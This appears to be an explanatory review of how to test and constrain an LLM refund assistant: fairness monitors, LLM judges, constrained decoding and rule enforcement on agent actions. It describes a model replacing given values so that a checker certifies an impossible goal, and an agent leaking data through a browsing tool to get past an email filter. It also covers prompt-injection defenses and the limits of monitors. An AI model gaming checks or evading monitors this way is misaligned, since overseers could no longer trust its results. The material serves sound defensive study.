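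Pandey and colleagues had a false alarm of this kind when they tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed the hidden reasons in a calendar. Their first analysis found a statistically significant difference between the two conditions, but the model had offered the same times in both. The software had counted a word that appeared more often in one condition. After correcting this, they found no leaks in 80 runs, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate.

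The shop could avoid part of this burden by keeping irrelevant details away from the assistant. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each reply only from information the system is allowed to use. Customers could fill in a form with the delivery date, the fault and whether they have a receipt, and the assistant would never read about the train. If a language model filled in the form from the customer's message, the train could still affect what it wrote, so the shop would have to test that step for stability too. The form would also leave out anything relevant that its designer hadn't foreseen.

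### Comparing customers with each other

A monitor can also find pairs in ordinary traffic without running the assistant again. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that stores every past input and decision. When a new decision arrives, the monitor searches for earlier inputs that were similar but led to a different decision, and gives any it finds to a human reviewer. The search took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters.

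In the shop example, such a monitor might find two customers with dead earpieces and lost receipts who got different decisions, only one of whom mentioned a train. But Gupta and colleagues assume that the same input always gives the same decision, whereas the assistant's decisions on identical tickets can differ by chance. Tickets with similar text can also deserve different decisions, such as requests made just before and just after the 30-day limit.

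A month without alarms would show only that no conflicting pair appeared in that month's tickets. Gupta and colleagues prove that a record without alarms doesn't imply that a model is robust in general. The formal monitors that Aceto and colleagues build for relational rules have the same limit. They read several traces at once and are sound (their verdicts are correct for the traces they observe) and violation-complete (they report any violation among those traces), but neither guarantee covers runs that never took place.

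### When the judge's own verdicts change

A language-model judge's verdicts can also change with parts of its context that shouldn't matter. The batching experiments described earlier showed this for the other items in a judge's prompt. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied the effect of the wording of the policy that the judge applies.

The researchers gave judges records of what AI agents had done, together with a safety policy. They restructured the policy's sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to a separate section at the front. Three people had to agree that each new version kept its meaning. To allow for randomness, the researchers also ran identical prompts several times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts differed. The table averages over the three kinds of rewording.

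| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Additional changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1 points. In one case, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request. The judge's verdict changed when the exceptions moved to the front, although they were irrelevant to the case.

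Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the judges do respond to the policy's content. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but in their own figures the meaningful change had a far larger effect.

The paper also reports that 18–43% of verdict changes in the four smaller models, and 31% in GPT-5.6-sol, were unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on clear cases after a rewording that kept the meaning. These shares include changes that would have happened anyway between identical runs. Rewording changed GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts no more often than rerunning did, so its 31% isn't evidence that wording affects it. A better measure is how much more often verdicts on clear cases changed after rewording than between identical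 runs. For the four smaller models, this difference was between 2.7 and 6.5 percentage points, excluding replies that the researchers' software couldn't read.

For the shop, an excess of a few points means that editing the judge's policy may change its verdicts on old cases even if the rules stay the same. Weng and colleagues used a short policy in English and note that the result may differ for rulebooks with hundreds of clauses.

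### Certifying how often a monitor misses violations

Some of a judge's mistakes are acceptable if the shop knows how common they are. Jawad and colleagues apply the Clopper–Pearson method to a judge's miss rate, which is the share of violations that it lets through. They also use it to choose the judge's instructions:

1. People label a sample of cases as violations or harmless, and set part of it aside for certification.
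2. A language model writes several versions of the judge's instructions, using only the rest of the sample.
3. The judge applies each version to the violations that were set aside, and the tester computes an upper bound on its miss rate.
4. The tester keeps the versions whose bound is below a chosen limit, and picks the one that lets through the most harmless cases.

Suppose the shop has 300 letters that wrongly approve refunds on gift cards, and the judge misses 6 of them. The 95% upper bound on the judge's miss rate is 3.9%. If the shop tried 20 versions of the instructions, correcting for multiple certificates raises the bound to about 5.5%.

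Jawad and colleagues tested this on texts with hidden instructions for the model, leaked system prompts and disclosures of personal data. They set limits of 10%, 20% or 30% on the miss rate, with 90% confidence. Every certified version stayed within its limit on new test cases. When they repeated one experiment on 50 random divisions of the data, all 49 certified versions met the 20% limit and all 50 met the 30% limit.

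Stricter limits made the judge less useful. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, one method let through 86% of harmless texts under a 30% limit but only 58% under a 10% limit. Choosing from a fixed set of 20 versions of the instructions produced no certified instructions in 4 of 12 settings for hidden instructions. A second method succeeded in all 12 by rewriting the instructions in response to earlier certification results. It restricts how much information from those results reaches the rewriting model, because the model could otherwise tailor the instructions to the sampled cases.

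Like the shop's certificate for flips, this one holds only while the distribution and the judge stay the same. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the judge. The experiments used judges that always choose the most probable token.

Xu's bound still applies to a monitor with a certified miss rate. The monitor can flag a larger share of violating traces than of compliant ones, but the difference can be at most the total variation distance. In the earlier example where the distance is 0.5, a judge that misses at most 10% of the unstable assistant's traces has to flag at least 40% of the stable one's. If the distance is 0, it has to flag at least 90%. The shop can reasonably certify a single-trace judge for refunds on gift cards, where the letter itself contains the violation, but it needs a second run to find out whether the train affected the decision.

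## What does constrained decoding guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Constrained decoding limits what the assistant can write by excluding tokens that would break a given grammar or schema, whereas a monitor checks what the assistant has already written. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, and a schema does the same for structured data, such as a form with named fields. The shop could use either to ensure that every reply contains exactly one of its three decisions, in a format its refund software can read.

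### How masking works

The standard method, which *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, relies on an incremental parser. This is a program that follows a text as it grows and keeps track of what the grammar allows next. The software repeats four steps until the reply is finished:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
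2. The parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks a token at random from this new distribution and adds it to the text.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and V is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

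q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(v), summed over all v in V.

Because step 3 changes the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, a shop with output-only access can't add masking itself. It needs a provider that offers masking, or an open model that it runs on its own computers. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running open models, support masking.

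### Valid form, if the reply finishes

If the reply finishes, it follows the grammar. This holds for every context, including ones an attacker wrote, and needs no confidence level. Without masking, the shop would have to bound how often replies break the format, for example with *BEAVER*. However, "approve" and "deny" both follow the grammar, so the guarantee doesn't help the customer on the train.

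Even the guarantee of valid form can fail in practice. Most systems stop a reply at a maximum length, which can cut a form off halfway. The refund software can't read the partial form, even if it could have been completed correctly. Masking can also reach a point where no token is allowed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the simplest version assumes there is always at least one allowed token. A tool that checks only for errors so far, and not whether the text can still be completed, may have to go back and try different tokens.

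Tools may also support only part of a schema language. If the shop's schema sets a maximum refund of €200 and the tool doesn't enforce maximums, every form will have an amount in the right field, but the amount could be €2,000. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests tools on thousands of real schemas for this reason.

Tokenisation causes subtler problems, because the model's tokens often don't match the symbols of the grammar. One token might contain a closing quotation mark and the comma after it. If a tool allows only one symbol at a time, it blocks this token and forces the model to write the same characters with tokens it would rarely use. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy, and presents a method that avoids them. Matching tokens to a grammar also requires preparation before decoding. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained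 Decoding*, this took earlier methods tens of minutes for common grammars, and its own method is about 18 times faster.

### How masking distorts decisions

Masking can change which decision the assistant makes. Suppose the shop's form has only two valid entries, "approve in full" and "deny for lack of receipt". For the headphones request, the model starts with "approve" 60% of the time and "deny" 40% of the time. After "approve", it would continue with "in full" only 10% of the time, because it usually adds a condition, such as asking for a bank statement. After "deny", it would continue with "for lack of receipt" 90% of the time.

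With masking, the software picks the first word before the ending can affect the choice, so the assistant approves 60% of the time, always in full. If the model wrote freely and the shop discarded every invalid reply, full approvals would make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of all replies and valid denials 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Approvals would then be 6/42, or 14%, of the valid replies.

In general, let a be the probability that the model starts with "approve", and let c₁ and c₂ be the probabilities of a valid ending after "approve" and "deny". The share of approvals is a with masking, and

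a × c₁ / [a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂]

among the model's own valid replies. The two can respond very differently to a change of context.

| Context | Starts with "approve" | Valid ending after "approve" | Valid ending after "deny" | Approvals with masking | Approvals among valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 60% | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| With a remark that leads to fewer conditions | 60% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
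| With a remark that leads to more approvals but also more conditions | 80% | 3.75% | 90% | 80% | 14% |

In the second row, the model is much more likely to approve in full than in the first, but masking hides this completely, so a tester who compares the masked assistant's decisions in those two contexts will find no change. That result is correct for the masked assistant, but the shop can't assume it holds for a version that writes freely and retries when the format is wrong. In the third row, masking creates a change of 20 percentage points that doesn't appear in the model's own valid replies.

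Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed this distortion in a real model. When they asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, the rate fell to 30%. The model often started with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

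Removing this distortion doesn't necessarily give the shop the right distribution, either. In the refund example, most approvals were conditional, and the form had no place for conditions. Masking turns these conditional approvals into full approvals, while discarding invalid replies removes them and leaves mostly denials. Adding "approve with conditions" to the form is a better solution.

### Correcting the distortion

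Park and colleagues call the problem of sampling without this distortion "grammar-aligned decoding". The goal is to remove invalid texts while keeping the relative probabilities of the valid ones. *AdapTrack* (2025) states formally that if the model is twice as likely to write one valid text as another, the ratio should stay two to one.

Discarding invalid replies and trying again achieves this exactly. In the refund example, 42% of free replies are valid, so a valid one takes 2.4 attempts on average. With a strict grammar and long texts, almost every attempt can fail.

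Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses earlier samples to estimate how much probability each path loses to invalid texts. If its first sample in the refund example is an approval, that sample shows that only 10% of the probability after "approve" leads to a valid ending. ASAp then lowers the weight of "approve" from 0.6 to 0.06, so the next sample is an approval with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) = 13%. After the first denial, it also lowers the weight of "deny" from 0.4 to 0.36, which brings the probability of approval to the correct 14%.

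Real grammars have far more paths. Park and colleagues took 2,000 samples per task with Mistral-7B, and on some tasks ASAp's distribution had barely improved by the end. On one programming task, ASAp gave a correct solution 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because masking happened to favour the most likely answer.

ASAp also doesn't suit the certificates described earlier, because each sample depends on the ones before it and the Clopper–Pearson method requires independent draws. The tester would have to stop the learning first and then certify the assistant with fixed weights. Since those weights depend on what the model would write in a particular context, the software has to learn them again for every ticket.

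*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The method generates several replies in parallel and gives each unfinished reply a weight, which falls when masking removes much of the probability for its next token. From time to time, the software copies replies with high weights and drops those with low ones.

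Of ten replies to the headphones request, six might start with "approve" and four with "deny". After the endings, each approval has a weight of 0.1 and each denial a weight of 0.9. If the software picks one reply in proportion to these weights, it picks an approval with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 3.6) = 14%. But the split varies by chance, and the average probability over all splits of ten replies is 17%. Using more replies brings this average closer to 14% but takes more computation. Lew and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that of beam search, a common method that also extends several texts at once. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses the technique to control meaning as well as form.

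*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. It instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes changes to a text and accepts or rejects them. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask in place, so it requires access to the weights.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small separate program called SHIM. They let the model write 1,000 replies without a grammar and record which are valid. SHIM learns from these to predict, for each possible next token, how likely the finished text is to be valid. During masking, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. Training takes at most five minutes, not counting the time to generate the 1,000 replies.

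The table shows Mistral-7B's averages over 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own distribution over valid texts, so lower is better.

| Method | Average distance | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, stopped after 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM, in its simpler full version | 0.04 | 2.5 |

ASAp needs far more than a hundred samples to converge, so its large distance from the target mostly reflects the small number of samples. The difference in speed is clearer. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one reply and SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. In a small comparison of speed alone, MCMC took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid reply. SHIM's accuracy was less consistent on database queries, where it came closer to the target than masking on three of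 four but did worse on the fourth.

SHIM's predictions depend on the position in the grammar and the next token but not on the customer's request, which is a drawback for stability that these tests weren't designed to measure. Suppose the shop trains SHIM on equal numbers of requests from the first two rows of the earlier table. The chance of a valid ending after "approve" is 10% in one context and 90% in the other, so SHIM learns the average, 50%. The assistant then approves with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.36) = 45% in both contexts, although the correct figures are 14% and 60%. SHIM reduces the average distortion but still hides the effect of the remark.

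### Choosing from a fixed list

These approximations are unnecessary when only a few texts are valid, because the software can get exact results by calculating the model's probability for each complete text and dividing by the total. For the two entries on the form, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.36, which become about 14% and 86%. Ordinary masking also gives the correct result if each decision is a single token and the reply ends there.

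With a fixed list and access to token probabilities, the tester needs one query per context instead of hundreds of runs. The tester can calculate the total variation distance, exact apart from rounding, for each of 300 random pairs of contexts. If no distance is above 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson method gives 95% confidence that at most 1.0% of pairs in the distribution have a distance above 0.05. Unlike the count of flips, this result isn't inflated by the assistant's own randomness.

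The tester should also record how much probability the mask removes. Suppose that without the mask, the model would reply with a question 99% of the time, and "approve", "deny" and "escalate" have probabilities of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. After masking, they become 60%, 30% and 10%. If a remark about a train raises the unmasked probability of "deny" from 0.003 to 0.006, approvals fall to 46% and denials rise to 46%. An increase of 0.3 percentage points before masking has become an increase of 16 points after it. When the allowed options have so little probability, the form is probably missing an option, such as asking the customer for more information.

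If the assistant reasons in writing first, each reading applies only to the reasoning in that run. The true probability of approval is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

P(approve) = Σ P(r) × P(approve | r), summed over every possible reasoning text r.

Suppose 70% of the possible reasoning leads to approval with probability 0.99, and the other 30% leads to approval with probability 0.02. The true approval rate is about 70%, but a single reading gives either 99% or 2%. Averaging many readings gives a good estimate of the true rate, but it takes almost as many runs as counting decisions because nearly all the randomness is in the reasoning.

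### Do formats harm reasoning?

The shop could therefore make the assistant easier to test by having it decide immediately, but its decisions might get worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that models scored lower on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a fixed format. Critics have objected that the prompts for structured answers were worse than those for free text. *CRANE* (2025) lets the model reason in free text and applies the grammar only to the parts that need it.

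Part of the disagreement may come from treating different formats as the same. If a form puts the decision before the explanation, the model can't use the explanation to decide, but it can if the explanation comes first. A grammar can also rule out the answer the task needs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies this by comparing what a model tends to write, what the task requires and what the constraint allows. When the constraint matched the task, it helped the small model Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, plausibly because larger models make fewer formal errors for the constraint to prevent.

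Correcting the distortion doesn't necessarily make a model more capable. In Park and colleagues' programming tests, masking and ASAp solved nearly the same set of problems, though they often found solutions at different rates. That difference would matter to the shop, because each customer gets only one reply.

The shop can put a free-text reasoning field before the decision and apply the fixed list only to the decision. It should then use its own tickets to compare accuracy with and without the form, since results for mathematics and code may not carry over to refund policies.

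### Does structure make decisions more stable?

Some engineers also expect a fixed structure to make a model more consistent. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* tested this on 26 models, using instructions in the prompt instead of constrained decoding. Before choosing an action, the model had to sort its information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals, and fill in a form in JSON, a common format for structured data. The tasks were everyday decisions for students, written in Korean.

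One experiment tested the effects of JSON formatting and sorting, separately and together. Twelve models answered each question repeatedly, and the researchers measured how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.960 for free text, 0.977 for JSON alone, 0.981 for sorting alone and 0.985 for both. But every JSON reply contains the same field names, which makes any two replies look more alike. When the researchers removed the field names, the benefit of JSON alone disappeared and the benefit of sorting remained.

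In the paper, when a model received its own earlier structured answer as context, the rate at which its decisions flipped fell by 82%, from 0.385 to 0.069. Both rates are for structured output. Free text had a flip rate of 0.080 in another part of the study, so structured output had little advantage over free text. This is only a rough comparison, because the free-text runs had one turn and the structured runs had two.

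The choice of fields mattered more. With irrelevant fields such as colour, animal and weather, the flip rate was 0.082, about the same as for free text. With time, place, participant, activity and object, it was 0.419. The researchers suspect that these details prompt the model to reconsider its decision, but they haven't tested this. A shop that adds a "location" field to its form could make the assistant less stable.

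The study repeated the same questions without adding irrelevant remarks, so it measured the models' own variation and their response to earlier answers. One of its authors has applied for patents on the method, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

Dhage (2026) tested stricter controls in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*. The tasks were calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract. Software took the model through four fixed steps, allowed one tool at each step, checked the results and retried after an error. Dhage ran each combination 100 times and measured reproducibility, the share of runs whose complete trace matched the most common trace. In a second version, the model also had to write its plan in JSON, and the software checked the plan before allowing any tool.

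| Model and task | No controls | Fixed steps | Fixed steps and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, loans | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, contract | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B, loans | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B, contract | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixed steps alone significantly improved reproducibility in one case and reduced it in two. Dhage traced this to the plans, which the models still wrote in free text. Two runs that used the same tools and reached the same result counted as different if one plan contained "load_document" and the other "Load Document". The tools, steps and results were already nearly identical without any controls.

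The later jump to 98–100% is partly due to a change in measurement. Once a plan passed the check, the software recorded a standard version of it instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording could no longer appear in the trace. The tasks also had only one correct sequence of steps. A refund under a vague policy has several defensible outcomes, and a check on the plan wouldn't determine which one the model picks.

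With the full version of the controls, Qwen ran 14–25% faster than with no controls, and Gemma ran 41–47% slower. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan, but didn't count the attempts.

In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose comparing only the properties that later steps use, which would have avoided the problem with the wording of plans. They also point out that a check may accept several results, so another run can still produce a different valid one. To reduce this variation, they suggest comparing several runs, adding human review or moving parts of the decision into fixed rules. For example, the shop's software could calculate from the order record whether a request is within the 30-day limit, and no remark in the customer's message would change the result.

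## What do explicit rules on an agent's actions guarantee?

The software around the refund assistant can block actions the assistant chooses. In policy enforcement, the model proposes an action, a separate program checks it against explicit rules and trusted data, and the software carries out the action only if it passes the check. Engineers mostly use this design for agents, which are systems in which a model chooses and takes actions through software tools.

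A proposed action is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. For the headphones, it might be `issue_refund(order 4471, €89)`. Suppose the shop allows a refund only if the order exists and the amount is at most €200.

1. The assistant reads the ticket and proposes the refund.
2. The checking program looks up order 4471 in the shop's database and compares €89 with the limit.
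3. If both conditions hold, the program passes the call to the payment software. Otherwise it blocks the call and sends the assistant an error message.

The checking program never reads the customer's message, so nothing in that message can get a €2,000 refund past it. This guarantee covers every context, including untested ones, and needs no confidence level. A similar rule that reads the product type from the order record can block every refund on a gift card, whereas sampling can only show that such refunds are rare. The guarantee fails if the database is wrong, the checking program has a bug, or the assistant can pay out money another way.

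### When the rules permit both decisions

The rule doesn't help the customer on the train. Her order exists and cost €89, so the program allows an approval. It also allows a denial, because a denial moves no money. The remark about the train could therefore lower the chance of approval from 90% to 40% without the agent breaking any rule.

Mandl and colleagues describe the same gap in software development. A company asks a coding agent to reject invalid bank account numbers but doesn't specify whether lowercase letters are valid. One run accepts them and another rejects them, but both pass every check. Adding the missing requirement fixes this.

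The shop can do something similar by making "deny" an action that the program also checks. The program could then block denials for faulty products within 30 days of delivery. Suppose the rules permit only one decision for 85% of tickets, and the program makes that decision whenever the assistant proposes another. Decisions can then flip in at most 15% of pairs, as long as the rules depend only on facts that irrelevant remarks can't change. If the program sends blocked proposals to a human instead, mentioning the train can still delay a refund that would otherwise be immediate.

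A rule can also make a small instability worse. If the assistant proposes a refund of €195 in one context and €205 in another, the €200 limit means the customer gets a refund only in the first.

### Why actions are easier to check than text

The shop might want an equally strict guarantee for the assistant's letters. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard for a model that can produce any finite text. The guard is a program that reads the prompt and the output, then blocks the output or lets it pass. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that an exact guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden.

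If an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, a guard can run it. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a text w is forbidden. They try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces w. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text. They then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict is the answer.

If no algorithm can decide what is forbidden, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them, and the corrected guard would decide exactly what is forbidden, which no algorithm can do. So a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

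For example, suppose the assistant can write programs, and the shop forbids any program that would delete its order records. A program could perform a long calculation and delete the records only if the calculation ends. To judge every such program correctly, a guard would have to determine whether any given program eventually stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it.

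Stopping the deletion itself is much easier. A monitor can check each action just before it happens and block any call to delete order records, without having to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact if someone has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. The guarantee doesn't cover harm in the content of a delivered text, because the monitor then has to evaluate the text.

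The shop can learn little from the theorem about how often a letter filter would be wrong, because the theorem counts texts however improbable they are. For any policy, Amer and colleagues construct a guard that lets no forbidden output through and rarely blocks a permitted one. The guard has a finite list of outputs that together cover, say, 99.9% of the model's probability. It passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else, so it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. If the policy is undecidable, no general method can produce these lists, although a suitable list still exists.

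Letters also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and an exact guard exists in principle. In practice, nobody has defined exactly which of the shop's letters "promise a refund", whereas the theorem assumes that the forbidden set is given.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide non-trivial properties of what arbitrary programs do. McCann proposes that programs only request actions and that a single checkpoint performs them. No monitor can predict in general whether a program's next action will break a policy, but the paper goes too far in claiming this of all runtime monitors, including those that see the action before it happens.

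McCann's more useful point is that the checkpoint has to cover every route to the harm it is meant to prevent. In one example, a company filters an agent's emails for sensitive data, but the agent leaks the data by putting it into a web address and opening that address with a browsing tool. Similarly, a limit on refunds won't protect the shop if the assistant can also issue vouchers.

### Rule languages in practice

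Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. A rule for large refunds could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
check amount_above_100
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any refund, the software checks the amount and, if it is above €100, prompts a person to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, start another action, or have a language model reconsider the proposal. The last option doesn't give the same guarantee, because it returns the decision to a model.

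In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. It also prevented every hazardous action by simulated household robots and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds. The result for code shows that a rule can be enforced exactly and still miss unsafe actions if its condition is incomplete. For example, a rule against destructive commands works only when the program behind `is_destructive_cmd` recognises the command.

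Writing good conditions takes work, and models do it imperfectly. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robots, about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also lets a model write the rules, but limits what the model can change later. It is mainly a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool with certain argument values, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

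A model writes the first set of rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise it takes effect automatically. For example, if an email tells the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger and the model proposes a rule allowing this, the solver detects the extra permission.

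On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent relies on a model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the policies. The solver addresses the second objection only if the approver reviews each expansion carefully. The model also writes the first set of rules, which the solver can't compare with anything earlier.

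Automatic narrowing can also change the refund assistant's decisions. If a remark about a train leads the model to remove permission for a refund, the assistant denies a refund it would otherwise have granted, and nobody has to approve the change. Shi and colleagues consider automatic narrowing safe because it only removes permissions.

Newer systems check more than the tool call. Mandl and colleagues describe APPA, which also inspects what a tool returns before the agent reads it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system that requires evidence from independent sources. To refund a customer, the assistant would first declare the refund and receive a random identifier. It would then ask the order database to confirm the purchase and the payment provider to confirm that the customer hasn't already been refunded. Each source cryptographically signs its answer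 together with the identifier and an expiry time. A central program verifies the signatures, applies the rules, and either performs the refund or issues a permit for it.

The assistant can't forge this evidence or reuse it for another refund, but a source can sign a statement that is false or that later becomes outdated. If the assistant handles two tickets about the same order at once, the payment provider might confirm for both that there has been no refund, and the shop would pay twice. So the payment software should check again just before it pays. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype but reports no measurements of its speed or effectiveness.

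### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

A customer with a faulty €600 camera could ask for four refunds of €150. Each is below the €200 limit, so a program that checks one call at a time allows them all. To prevent this, the program has to remember earlier refunds on the order and allow a new one only if

refunds so far + new refund ≤ €200.

Pandey and colleagues tested this kind of failure with a calendar agent whose user had consented to disclosure only up to a total limit. The agent, built on Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was permissible on its own. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose hardly helped: 20 of 60 runs still exceeded the limit. A guard that kept a running total prevented all the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

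The running total works because the designer knew which quantity to add up. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an agent can still split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and that no rule in the system checks whether the declared action matches what the user wants.

Pandey and colleagues also checked the published designs of six existing safeguards against eight kinds of violation, without running the code. CaMeL, a 2025 system that tracks how data moves through an agent's steps, covered five of the eight but not violations of cumulative limits. Two other systems covered seven. None of the six could detect that an irrelevant detail had changed a decision, because that requires comparing two runs.

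### Rules that need judgement

A program can easily check "within 30 days of delivery", but not "in reasonable condition". Someone has to decide which conditions to leave to code and which to a person or a language model. A shop with a two-page refund policy can sort them by hand, but a bank with thousands of regulatory obligations may want a model to do it.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can distinguish conditions that a fixed procedure can settle from those that need judgement. Four models from three companies sorted 832 conditions into these two groups. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from a US financial regulator.

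No model was consistently more cautious than the others. GPT-4o wrongly called 1% of the judgement conditions in the regulations checkable, but 71% of those in the rules for a credit agent. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they mention fields such as `customer_consent_logged`. Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of borderline conditions and 5% of clear ones when they were reworded without changing their meaning. So if a model translates the shop's policy into rules, the choice of which rules to automate may depend on irrelevant wording.

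More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but agreement didn't reliably indicate accuracy. On the 71 conditions where the new instructions made the models unanimous, they were right 57.7% of the time. Labeling all 71 as checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

The sample of agent rules had only 24 conditions that needed judgement, and another model provided the reference answers for the regulations. But models also disagreed on 53 conditions that a person had sorted.

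Rhodes's own method has a model write a check for each condition and then tests the check. The check must use only data that the agent can't alter, its result must be able to change when the data change, and it must give the same result when software rewords the record. On the credit agent's rules, 85% of the conditions that passed were actually checkable, compared with 83% when the four models only had to agree. The method also automated only half as many conditions, so a person still needs to review the sorting.

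### Values that the model supplies

Even a clear rule can fail if the assistant supplies the facts the rule depends on. Suppose the tool call includes the number of days since delivery, and the program checks that this number is at most 30. If the assistant writes "12" for headphones delivered 45 days ago, the call will pass the check. To prevent this, the program has to read the delivery date from the order record.

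*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) measured how much this matters. In its system, a language model proposes a design, such as an electronic filter, and an ordinary program uses the laws of physics to determine whether the design meets the goal. The program can certify the design, report that the goal is impossible, or return an inconclusive result.

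Some goals were deliberately impossible. In one, the model had to verify that two orbiting objects, with masses 36 and 29 times that of the sun, had a "chirp mass" (a quantity calculated from the two masses) of 50. The true value is 28.1. When the model could enter the masses itself, it sometimes replaced them with a pair that does give 50, so the program calculated correctly but certified the wrong system.

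Vyas and Stoev prevented this by storing the masses where the model couldn't change them and having the program calculate the result. The table shows how many impossible goals received a certificate.

| Test | Model supplies the values | Program derives the result from fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics, temperature 0 | 10 of 15 | Not in this comparison |
| Astrophysics, temperature 1 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
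| Astrophysics, with a deliberate software fault | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five fields of science, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Five fields of science, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

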